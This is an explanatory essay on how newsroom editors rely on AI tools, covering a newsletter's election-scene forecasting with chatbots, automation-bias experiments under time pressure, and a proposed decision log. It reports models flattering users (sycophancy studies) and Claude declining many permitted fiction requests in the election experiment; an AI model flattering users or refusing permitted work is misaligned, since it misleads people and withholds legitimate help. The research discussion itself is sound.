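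A language model's confident wording could lead to commission errors if an editor treats it as evidence and skips a phone call to check. It could lead to omission errors if an editor asks the model to check a draft for problems, gets a positive summary, and stops looking. Both seem likely, given how pilots responded to a false fire message, but nobody seems to have tested whether editors check less when a model's answer is worded confidently.

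### The election-night scenes

Repeating a question many times and counting the answers seems like a way to get a probability from a model that won't state one reliably. Rational Ground's *We Built Our Own Election Forecast* (2026) describes how the newsletter tried this before the midterms. Every day, it asked Claude and ChatGPT to write a television drama scene in which an anchor announces the winner of a real race. If the anchor called the race for a candidate in seven scenes out of ten, the newsletter counted that as a 70 percent chance "in ChatGPT's eyes". Its writer, Justin Hart, took the idea from a 2024 study by the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham, in which ChatGPT predicted better when it told a story set in the future than when it answered directly. Hart says the method worked best when the answer was already in the model's training data, but the midterm results could not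 be.

The models wrote each scene in two versions. For the "blind" version, they received only the race, the candidates and the date. For the "briefed" version, they also received polls and fundraising figures, but not the newsletter's own forecast. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican, Ken Paxton, won in most blind scenes. The Democrat, James Talarico, won in all 24 briefed scenes that gave a clear result. The newsletter's statistical forecast gave Talarico 65 percent.

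If each scene had been a random draw with a 65 percent chance of a Talarico win, 24 wins in a row would have happened about once in 31,000 attempts. The scenes were clearly not random draws at those odds, but that doesn't mean Talarico was certain to win.

The forecast is also a count, since Rational Ground simulates the election 20,000 times and reports how often each side wins. The size of the polling error varies between simulations, and one error can affect every state together. Rational Ground's *If Florida Is Right, the Senate Is a Coin Flip* (2026) calculated on election day that if polls everywhere had underrated Republicans by 1.5 points, the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate would fall from 76 to 61 percent. With an error of 2.9 points, about the size of the one in 2024, it would be 24 percent. In the scenes, the model is given the same briefing each time and only the writing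 varies. The twenty-four scenes are therefore good evidence of what the model would write in a twenty-fifth, but poor evidence of what voters will do.

The task also requires naming a winner. A forecaster who gives Talarico a 65 percent chance will name him every time, and so will one who gives him 99 percent, so a unanimous count can't show which probability a forecaster would give if asked. Hart saw part of this. He observed that the models "like a clean story", and gave the scenes a weight of only 20 percent when he combined them with his forecast.

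Some scenes are also missing from the count. Rational Ground reports that Claude either declined to write or added a disclaimer for about 45 percent of the blind scenes and 17 percent of the briefed ones, while ChatGPT never declined. If Claude declined more often when a race was close, the remaining scenes would make close races look more settled than they were.

James Talarico won the Texas Senate race. KJZZ's *Democrat James Talarico wins Texas Senate seat* (2026) reports that the Associated Press called it for him, and CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) projected the same result. A forecast of 100 percent therefore gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and a forecast of 65 percent gets 0.12. If Paxton had won, the scores would have been 1 and 0.42. If Talarico's true chance was 65 percent, a forecast of 100 percent would score 0.35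 on average, and a forecast of 65 percent would score 0.23. His win is only about one and a half times as likely if he was certain to win as it is if he had a 65 percent chance, so it is weak evidence for the scenes over the forecast.

Talarico's margin is a better reason to doubt that his win was ever certain. Early results had him winning by 55.1 to 43 percent, when a polling average had put him about two points ahead (Jaime, 2026, *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?*). The polls were off by about ten points, and an equally large error in the other direction would have given Paxton a comfortable win and made all 24 scenes wrong. In South Carolina, the Republican lost despite leading the polls by about two points. Betting markets had given her a 70 percent chance of winning, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*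 (2026). A model that always picked the leader in the polls would have predicted her win just as consistently.

A fair test needs many races. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, grades FiftyPlusOne's forecasts seat by seat and finds them better calibrated than most, though the site was evaluating its own forecasts. To test the scenes, one could take the close races in which every scene agreed and count how often the scenes were right. This would still be limited evidence, because close races on the same night share much of the same polling error. Hart, in *Tomorrow Night, Live*, promised to score the AIs the day after the election, but no score seems to be public.

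### Answers that move towards the editor's view

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and editors rarely ask neutral questions. An editor who asks "This is a great scoop, should we run it?" has already shown which answer she hopes for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and had more trust in the model that gave them.

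A model may also draw on information stored from the user's earlier conversations. The Princeton researchers had 167 people in five states put the same political questions to ChatGPT twice with its memory on and twice with it off, to separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers. CITP Blog reports that memory changed the answers by more than that variation. The shift towards the user's own party was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could have been chance (p = 0.07). An earlier round, before the election, had found a clearer lean towards users' politics. The results are preliminary, and the researchers used two other AI models to rate the slant of the answers. The results suggest that an editor should worry more about what she writes in her question than about what ChatGPT has stored about her.

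A model's agreement can mislead an editor. Suppose she thinks a story is 60 percent likely to be true and asks a colleague who agrees with her 80 percent of the time when she is right and 30 percent when she is wrong. If the colleague agrees, her estimate should rise to 80 percent. If she instead asks a model that agrees 90 percent of the time when she is right and 80 percent when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 63 percent. If she gives the model's agreement the same weight as the colleague's, she may publish a story she should have held back.

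This hardly looks like automation bias, because the editor seems to be following her own judgement. But the model's agreement may replace other evidence, such as the phone call she would have made if she had stayed 60 percent sure. The usual measure of reliance can't detect this, because the editor didn't change her mind. An experiment would have to record whether she then checked the story. Nobody seems to have run one with editors, and the studies of sycophancy have used members of the public asking about politics or their private lives.

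### Reasons that persuade either way

A language model can produce a plausible case for almost any verdict, whereas a score of 87 comes without reasons. Grok's explanations for two of its Senate predictions show that such a case may prove little. In Texas, a Republican state where the Democrat had good polls, Grok predicted a Democratic win because the state was "still red, but not enough to overcome the headwinds". Given the same two factors in Kansas, it predicted a Republican win because "red state fundamentals outweigh the surprisingly competitive polling". Both explanations sound sensible, and swapping them would have produced two equally sensible predictions. The Texas prediction was right and the Kansas one was wrong, but a reader couldn't have told that from the explanations.

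Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on the model's answers, correct or not. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can therefore help people judge an answer if they carry information about whether it is right.

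The sources behind an AI summary help only if someone opens them. Editor & Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage* (2026) discusses an AI summary that called right-wing coverage of a congressman "generally favorable". A reporter who traced the phrase to its sources might find a single story that several publications had run. The article was paid for by a software vendor that sells a tool for this kind of tracing, but the advice to check sources is sound without the tool.

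A persuasive explanation could make an editor confident in a commission error she would otherwise have doubted, because she can repeat the model's reasons to her colleagues as if they were her own. It is unknown whether editors are more or less vulnerable than the participants in these studies. Their job involves looking for flaws in arguments, but it also involves rewarding clear prose, which could make them more receptive to a well-written explanation.

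### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and as written, these rules address all three problems. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. They rank a confident wrong answer last, below giving no answer. The spec also says that models should not flatter users, and that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. Models should help people reach their own decisions without steering them.

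Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty. It also asks Claude to be cautious about promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. The constitution accepts people relying on AI as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust responds to whether the source is reliable. This is close to the idea of justified trust, and it depends on evidence of reliability that an editor asking a model "should we run this?" doesn't have.

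These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, so an editor can't treat them as a measurement of what the models do. They also don't settle how a model should handle a particular request. Claude sometimes refused to write an election-night scene, and it began one about the Senate race in Maine with a note that it didn't want "to present an invented result as a real projection", which is candid about uncertainty. ChatGPT wrote every scene it was asked for. That doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules, because the request was for fiction and the newsletter turned the fiction into a percentage. An editor who asks for one word and no hedging puts a model in a similar position, because it is hard for the model to follow her instruction and also state its uncertainty.

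### Two replies to one question

Suppose a reliable source has leaked a memo about closing a hospital's emergency department. At eight in the evening, an editor asks a model whether to run the story that night. The model might reply, "Yes, run it. The memo reads as authentic and the public interest is clear."

A more useful reply would start by defining the event being predicted, which is that the hospital's board has approved the closure, as the draft claims, and not merely discussed it. It would put the chance at between 55 and 80 percent and add that this range is a rough judgement with no track record behind it. It would point out that the memo has no date, that nobody except the source has confirmed it, and that the hospital hasn't had a chance to respond. It would also describe what would change the advice. Confirmation from a board member would raise the chance above 90 percent. Minutes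 listing closure as one of three options would mean the draft was wrong, although a story about the options might stand.

If the editor thinks a false report would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, she needs to be at least 90 percent sure before publishing. The whole range is below 90 percent, so she should hold the story and phone sources, wherever in the range the true probability lies. A range of 80 to 97 percent would have left the decision open.

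Naming the event also prevents the common mistake of confusing a share of the vote with a chance of winning. Jaime writes that one polling average gave Talarico "a 48.5% chance" and Paxton 46.3, but those figures were shares of the vote in polls. The 67 percent from a betting market was a chance of winning. A model's reply that gave only "67 percent" or "48.5 percent" would invite the same confusion.

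The longer reply has weaknesses too, since its range could be badly wrong and its length and careful tone might make the editor trust it more than she should. Its main advantage is that much of it is useful even if she doesn't trust the model at all, because she can see for herself that the memo has no date. The bare verdict fails the condition that an editor needs enough information to disagree, because she can only obey or refuse it. Nobody seems to have compared how editors on a real shift respond to these two kinds of reply.

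*The Wall Street Journal's New AI Tool Forecasts Issues* (White, 2026) lists a Nieman Lab report on Doppler, the Journal's AI tool for forecasting the issues that will shape the midterms. An issue could "shape" an election by being the one most voters mention to pollsters, the one campaigns spend most on, or the one that changes most votes, and these might be three different issues. If editors used such a forecast to assign reporters, they would need to know which of these "shape" meant to check the forecast after polling day. They would also need to allow for the effect of their own coverage, which could make an issue more prominent.

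### AlaskaNews and automatic publication

At AlaskaNews, a site launched in 2026, what a language model judges to be news mostly goes straight to publication. An AI agent called Walter collects council agendas, meeting recordings, public notices and similar material, and writes stories from them. The site's founders are the twin technology entrepreneurs Lee and Lucas Brown. In *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska*, Schlosser (2026) describes their aim as replacing the traditional newsroom with AI. The site publishes about 20 local items a day, according to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026).

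Walter's news judgement is part of its instructions. When Nat Herz, executive editor of the Anchorage Press, interviewed the agent, it listed the signals it looks for, including decisions, deadlines, votes, spending, conflict and named people (quoted in Chua, 2026, *Judgment Call*). A model's description of its own workings may be inaccurate, but if the list is roughly right, the agent favours things that leave a document behind. A council that quietly stops inspecting restaurants may produce no decision, vote or deadline for the agent to find.

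Accounts differ on how much people check the system's stories. Chua writes that most stories go out automatically and that people review some of them. In KYUK's *This Alaska journalist interviewed an AI 'news reporter'* (2026), Herz says more cautiously that the system posts stories without human intervention "in some cases". CommsTrader's *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* claims that a human editor, Cale Green, checks the facts before stories reach the public. That article seems to be a rewrite of Schlosser's, so it deserves less weight, though Chua was also relying on Herz's reporting. One editor could in principle check everything, since 20 items a day at 15 minutes each would take five hours.

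When nobody reads a story before publication, no editor can follow or refuse Walter's recommendation, so the output is no longer advice and "automation bias" is the wrong term for what can go wrong. The people who chose the signals and decided which stories could skip review made the editorial decisions earlier. They include a conservative pollster and a man who has worked as a communications aide to Alaska's Republican governor, which is why Herz asked about the owners' motives, and Walter replied that it couldn't speak for them.

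Chua argues that such stories should be compared with having no story, since no reporter would otherwise have covered most of these meetings. That is a good argument for an item about Juneau's new summer sales tax, where an error would be a nuisance but easy to correct. It is weaker for another item Marketplace mentions, about a man ticketed for killing a bull moose out of season. If the agent confused two people's names, the wrongly accused man would have been better off with no story. A publisher could let the tax story through and hold the moose story for a person to check, but only if the system sorts stories by the harm an error would do as well as by how newsworthy they are.

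## Deadline pressure and ways to reduce over-reliance

Holding a risky story for human review helps only if the reviewer has time to check it. An editor ten minutes from a bulletin may not, and many people expect that she will then rely on the tool too much.

Deadline pressure is likely to make an editor rely more on the tool. She doesn't have time to find an original file or phone a witness, and the tool has already given her an answer she can use. She can also see that a rival has published the story, whereas an error may come to light much later or never. Anchoring could add to the effect. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) points out that hurried people may move less far from the first answer they see.

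Deadlines make people worse at judging things unaided. Suppose an editor picks the right leads 85 percent of the time when she has half an hour and 65 percent when she has two minutes, and the tool is right 75 percent of the time. She should usually trust herself when she has half an hour and the tool when she has two minutes. Relying more on the tool under pressure is therefore not a fault in itself. To show over-reliance, researchers have to find that hurried people more often give up a correct judgement.

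### Experiments with time limits

Swaroop and colleagues had 316 online participants spend twenty minutes on logic puzzles, in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw its recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some never saw it. The researchers also put some participants under time pressure, using a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle.

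| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Bad advice accepted, no timer | Bad advice accepted, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 41 to 59 percent is the clearest evidence that time pressure makes people accept bad advice. It probably overstates over-reliance, because it includes mistakes that participants would have made without the advice, and the timer made unaided answers worse too.

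Following the advice was still a good strategy for most purposes. The researchers gave one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one. At the speeds in the table, a hurried participant who saw the advice with the puzzle would finish about 29 puzzles in twenty minutes and earn about 22 points. One who had to answer first would finish about 22 puzzles and earn about 17 points, and one without advice would earn about 14. The participant who saw the advice at once would also lose about eight points to mistakes, compared with five for the one who answered first. Answering first would be better only if a lost point did more than about twice as much harm as an earned point did good. That could easily be true of decisions to publish, but probably not of decisions about which press release to open.

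In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timer in alternate blocks. They accepted bad advice 51 percent of the time without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it was removed. If editors do the same, habits from election nights and breaking news could carry over into quiet shifts, and comparing an editor's busy and quiet shifts would understate the effect of deadlines.

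Time pressure had a different effect on pathologists. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* is a longer analysis of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

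The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level one genetic test requires. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. In those cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Pressure therefore seemed to make the errors larger but no more frequent. But estimates varied so much that chance could easily produce a gap of this size between two sets of 19 cases. Some of the 38 overturned estimates may also be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image, since no group repeated the task without the AI.

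The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is stronger, but the effect was small. On average, participants moved 48 percent of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 54 percent of the way with it. If a pathologist's own estimate was 20 and the AI's was 40, she would settle on 29.6 without the countdown and 30.8 with it. The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. An editor who adjusts her own readership forecast after seeing a tool's is doing a similar task, and a deadline might shift her number slightly without changing which story she leads with.

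A more recent experiment shows how greater reliance on automation under pressure can be sensible. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

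Participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of the two-second trials and 14.8 percent of the ten-second trials. Across all trials, their accuracy rose from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent after they saw the system's verdict, with a larger gain at two seconds than at ten. They would have been much more accurate if they had followed the system every time. The faces had disappeared from the screen by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could check it only against their memory.

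When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 percent of its starting level in the two-second trials and by 31 percent in the ten-second trials. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out a real effect. Participants' own confidence seems to have mattered more than the quality of the advice. Those who had only guessed switched to the system's answer in 30 percent of trials when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had felt certain switched in 6.7 percent of trials in both cases.

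Automated aids don't always offset the effects of time pressure. In an experiment with airport X-ray images, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure. Participants were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without one (88.3 percent). Time pressure increased missed dangerous items more than it increased false alarms. If the same holds in newsrooms, hurried editors would make more omission errors.

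Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues (2023), who found that people with less time to reconsider a first answer usually relied on the AI less. This may be because people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have. An editor in a hurry would then tend to follow the tool if she saw its advice first, but keep her own judgement if she had already made up her mind.

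None of these experiments tested editors on deadline. The closest evidence from journalism is the role-playing study of the DeFake detector. It suggests that deadline pressure can lead journalists to use a detector, but not that they then make more mistakes than they would with more time.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-supported remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the tool's. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this reduced over-reliance and that people who enjoy thinking hard gained most from such methods. In the timed puzzles, answering first lowered the acceptance of bad advice from 59 to 44 percent, but it added 14 seconds to a 41-second decision and hardly changed average accuracy.

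The effect of answering before seeing the advice varied between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups according to how often they accepted bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the accuracy of the group that accepted more bad advice from 55 to 70 percent. The other group was about equally accurate either way, but faster when the advice was shown from the start. This analysis was exploratory, though people's tendency to accept bad advice was fairly stable between the two halves of the session. A newsroom might therefore do better to slow down editors who tend to accept bad advice, and only on difficult items, than to slow down all editors on every item.

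Forming an opinion before seeing AI advice may add less time for experts. Fogliato et al. (2022) compared ways of presenting AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists who were reading X-rays. Swaroop and colleagues report that these radiologists took about the same time whether they saw the advice before or after forming an opinion. They also warn that experts who have already done the work may pay too little attention to good advice.

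Another approach is to hide the advice unless an editor asks for it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people did a face-matching task with a system that was right 92.5 percent of the time. When participants had to press a key to see the system's answer, they did so in about a quarter of trials. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer was always visible. People who didn't look avoided some of the system's mistakes but missed much of its correct advice, and people who did look tended to follow its advice, right or wrong.

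Software can also show its verdict only when it differs from the editor's, which saves time because she reconsiders only the disputed items. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 people. Participants accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when the verdict was always visible. But in another 1.9 percent of decisions, the participant and the system made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. Final accuracy was 93.2 percent, compared with about 92.3 percent when the verdict was always visible, and the difference was not statistically significant.

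Those shared mistakes would matter more in a newsroom, where an editor and a ranking tool may undervalue the same subjects for the same reasons. An editor who gets no alert might also take that as confirmation. Neither method suits a long ranked list, because nobody can record a view of 400 documents before seeing the tool's ranking.

### Uncertainty, warnings and second editors

An indication of how sure a tool is takes only a second to read, but it may not make people more accurate. In a further experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants could ask for a score showing how similar two faces were, in addition to the system's verdict. They did so in about one trial in eight, apparently when they already doubted the verdict. After seeing the score they followed the advice less, which made them less accurate when the advice was right but not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

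However, a similarity score isn't a probability, and participants had to remember that the system treated anything above 60 percent as a match. Editors would probably find it easier to use a few bands with known error rates, such as the three-level signal that worked about as well as exact probabilities in the fact-checking experiment. That experiment didn't test people under a deadline, so the main reason to use bands on a busy shift is that they're quick to read.

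Warning people that a tool can make errors seems to work better than reminding them of their own responsibility. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants received general information, some were told that the system could make errors, and some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about possible errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers.

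Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but the checking may not have caused the better choices, since conscientious people may do both. A general warning may not be enough, since the flight-simulator participants had received one and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A more specific warning, such as "wrong on one in three reader tips last month", would help an editor decide where to spend her time. It takes a few seconds to read, but the checks it prompts take much longer, so it is most useful when it directs her to a few items.

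The result on responsibility is awkward for publishers whose main safeguard is a policy that holds editors accountable, because a reminder of that policy beside the score can't be relied on to make editors check. Accountability may still be worth having, since someone should answer to a person the newspaper has wronged.

Adding a second editor takes the most time, so it is best kept for serious items. Suppose an editor approves one in ten false stories. If a second editor works independently and has the same error rate, both will approve only one in a hundred. If the second editor sees the same score and the first editor's note saying "looks fine", the pair could approve close to one in ten. The flight-simulator pairs showed that a second person doesn't automatically reduce errors.

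The second editor should therefore see the story and the source material before she sees the score or her colleague's opinion. If each review takes ten minutes, a desk could manage three a night but not forty. The desk should decide in advance which stories qualify, because on deadline somebody will have a reason to make an exception. The list might include any accusation against a named person, any unverified video of violence and any election call.

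Another remedy is to miss the deadline, as the networks could have done in 2000. An experiment that makes participants choose within ten seconds rules out this option, so its results may make deadline pressure seem harder to avoid than it is in a newsroom.

### What newsrooms evaluate

To choose among these remedies, a newsroom needs to know how its own editors respond to recommendations. Published research offers little help. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), a review for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, finds that researchers have written a lot about how news organisations use AI tools but little about how they should evaluate them. The review had to begin with other fields, where most evaluations start with a tool's output because examining its inner workings is practically impossible.

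Amy Mitchell, the centre's director, writes in a note to the review that newsrooms first used AI mainly to produce content and aimed for 100 percent accuracy. They now use it to help staff in more complicated ways, and she argues that no single set of measures suits all these uses. A newsroom should first work out what problem it wants to solve and how staff will use the output. She wants researchers to study, among other things, how well human review and correction work and how to adjust an evaluation when a model changes. Existing journalism research omits the business side, so publishers can't use it to judge whether the time a tool saves is worth its cost.

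Testing the output is still a necessary first step, and many newsrooms may not have taken it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* argues that the tests AI companies use rarely measure what matters in a newsroom. In *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, also in the Review, Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, says that informal "vibe checks" only show which chatbot's style a journalist prefers. The article describes more rigorous tests that journalists and academics built together.

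Accuracy tests can show that a tool is right 75 percent of the time, but not whether editors reject its good advice or accept its bad advice, or whether they do either more often close to deadline. A newsroom can only learn that by recording editors' decisions as they make them.

### A log for one shift

For each item, the log needs entries for the editor's first view, the tool's advice, her final decision, and the outcome. The software should also record the time of each entry and the version of the tool, since an update may make the earlier figures obsolete.

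At a hypothetical news desk, 300 items arrive during an evening shift, including council papers, press releases, police alerts and readers' tips. A tool ranks them and shows the editor the top 40, with advice to assign each one to a reporter or pass. In a test, the editor presses a key for "assign" or "pass" on each item before seeing the tool's recommendation. Because the ranking is also advice, the software shuffles the 40 items and hides their scores. At ten seconds an item, this takes less than seven minutes of the shift.

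At 4.20 p.m. she decides not to assign a planning paper about a school extension. The tool then recommends assigning it. She rereads the paper, finds that the school will lose its playing field for two years, and assigns it. At 6.40 she assigns a reader's complaint about missed bin collections. The tool recommends rejecting it, but three other people have phoned about the same streets, so she keeps to her decision.

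The evening newsletter closes at 8 p.m. At 7.52 the editor decides not to assign a police alert about a road closure, then sees that the tool recommends assigning it and changes her mind within 30 seconds. At 7.55 she decides to assign a press release about hospital parking charges, sees that the tool recommends "pass", and drops it without opening the attachment.

A week later, two editors from another desk judge all 40 items as they originally arrived. They don't know what the tool advised or what happened to each item, because an item would look more newsworthy if they knew it had become a story. They settle disagreements by discussion and conclude that the editor's final decisions were right on the school, the bins and the road closure, and wrong on the parking charges.

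| | Ordinary decisions | Decisions made within two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 28 | 12 |
| First view right | 21 | 7 |
| Tool right | 21 | 9 |
| Final decision right | 23 | 9 |
| Right first views given up for wrong advice | 1 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong first views corrected after right advice | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

In the fast decisions, the editor followed the tool every time it disagreed with her. Her over-reliance was 100 percent by the usual measure, yet she got nine items right instead of the seven she would have got right alone. Following the tool in the last few minutes was sensible if the two stories she got wrong by doing so were minor. If one of them was a warning about contaminated water, the desk should send that kind of item to a second editor, however busy the shift. In the ordinary decisions, she relied on the tool too little, rejecting good advice twice and accepting bad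 advice only once.

The editor was right in four of the six cases where she overrode the tool (67 percent) and in 28 of the 34 where she accepted its advice (82 percent). This difference doesn't necessarily mean she should override it less often, because she and the tool had agreed from the start in 24 of the 34 cases, and many of those were probably easy.

Both her overrides and her changes of mind improved the result. She overrode the tool on six items and got four right, whereas following it would have given her two. She changed her mind on ten items and got seven right, whereas keeping to her first view would have given her three.

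The desk can't use these 40 items to judge the 260 that the tool ranked lower. Each evening the software picks ten of those at random, and someone spends about twenty minutes reading them the next day, usually finding nothing. Suppose that after 25 shifts the desk has read 250 low-ranked items and found five that deserved a story. That rate of 2 percent suggests that the tool ranks about five such stories too low each shift, though the true figure could be anywhere from about two to twelve. The desk can then decide whether to show editors more than 40 items.

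One shift is also weak evidence of over-reliance, since "2 of 2" could easily be luck. At the same pace, 25 shifts would provide about 50 fast decisions in which the editor was right and the tool was wrong. A measured over-reliance rate of 50 percent would then have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

Editors can distort the log in two ways. They may give careless first views because they know the advice is coming, which would make the tool look more helpful than it is. Withholding the advice on a few random low-stakes items would show how well they decide on their own. Editors may also enter whatever they expect the tool to recommend, especially if managers can use the log for discipline, as Law360's staff had reason to fear with their bias tool. It would be safer to give each editor her own figures privately and report only the desk's totals to managers.

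The desk still can't tell from the log whether the deadline caused the difference between the two columns, because the items that arrive just before 8 p.m. may differ in kind. To find out, the desk could put a two-minute limit on a random half of the ordinary items and let the editor reopen any of them afterwards, so no story is lost. This limit would feel less urgent than a real deadline, much as the pathologists' countdown differed from a heavy caseload. But after 40 shifts, each half would contain about 100 cases in which the editor was right and the tool was wrong, enough to distinguish an over-reliance rate of 20 percent from one of 40 percent.
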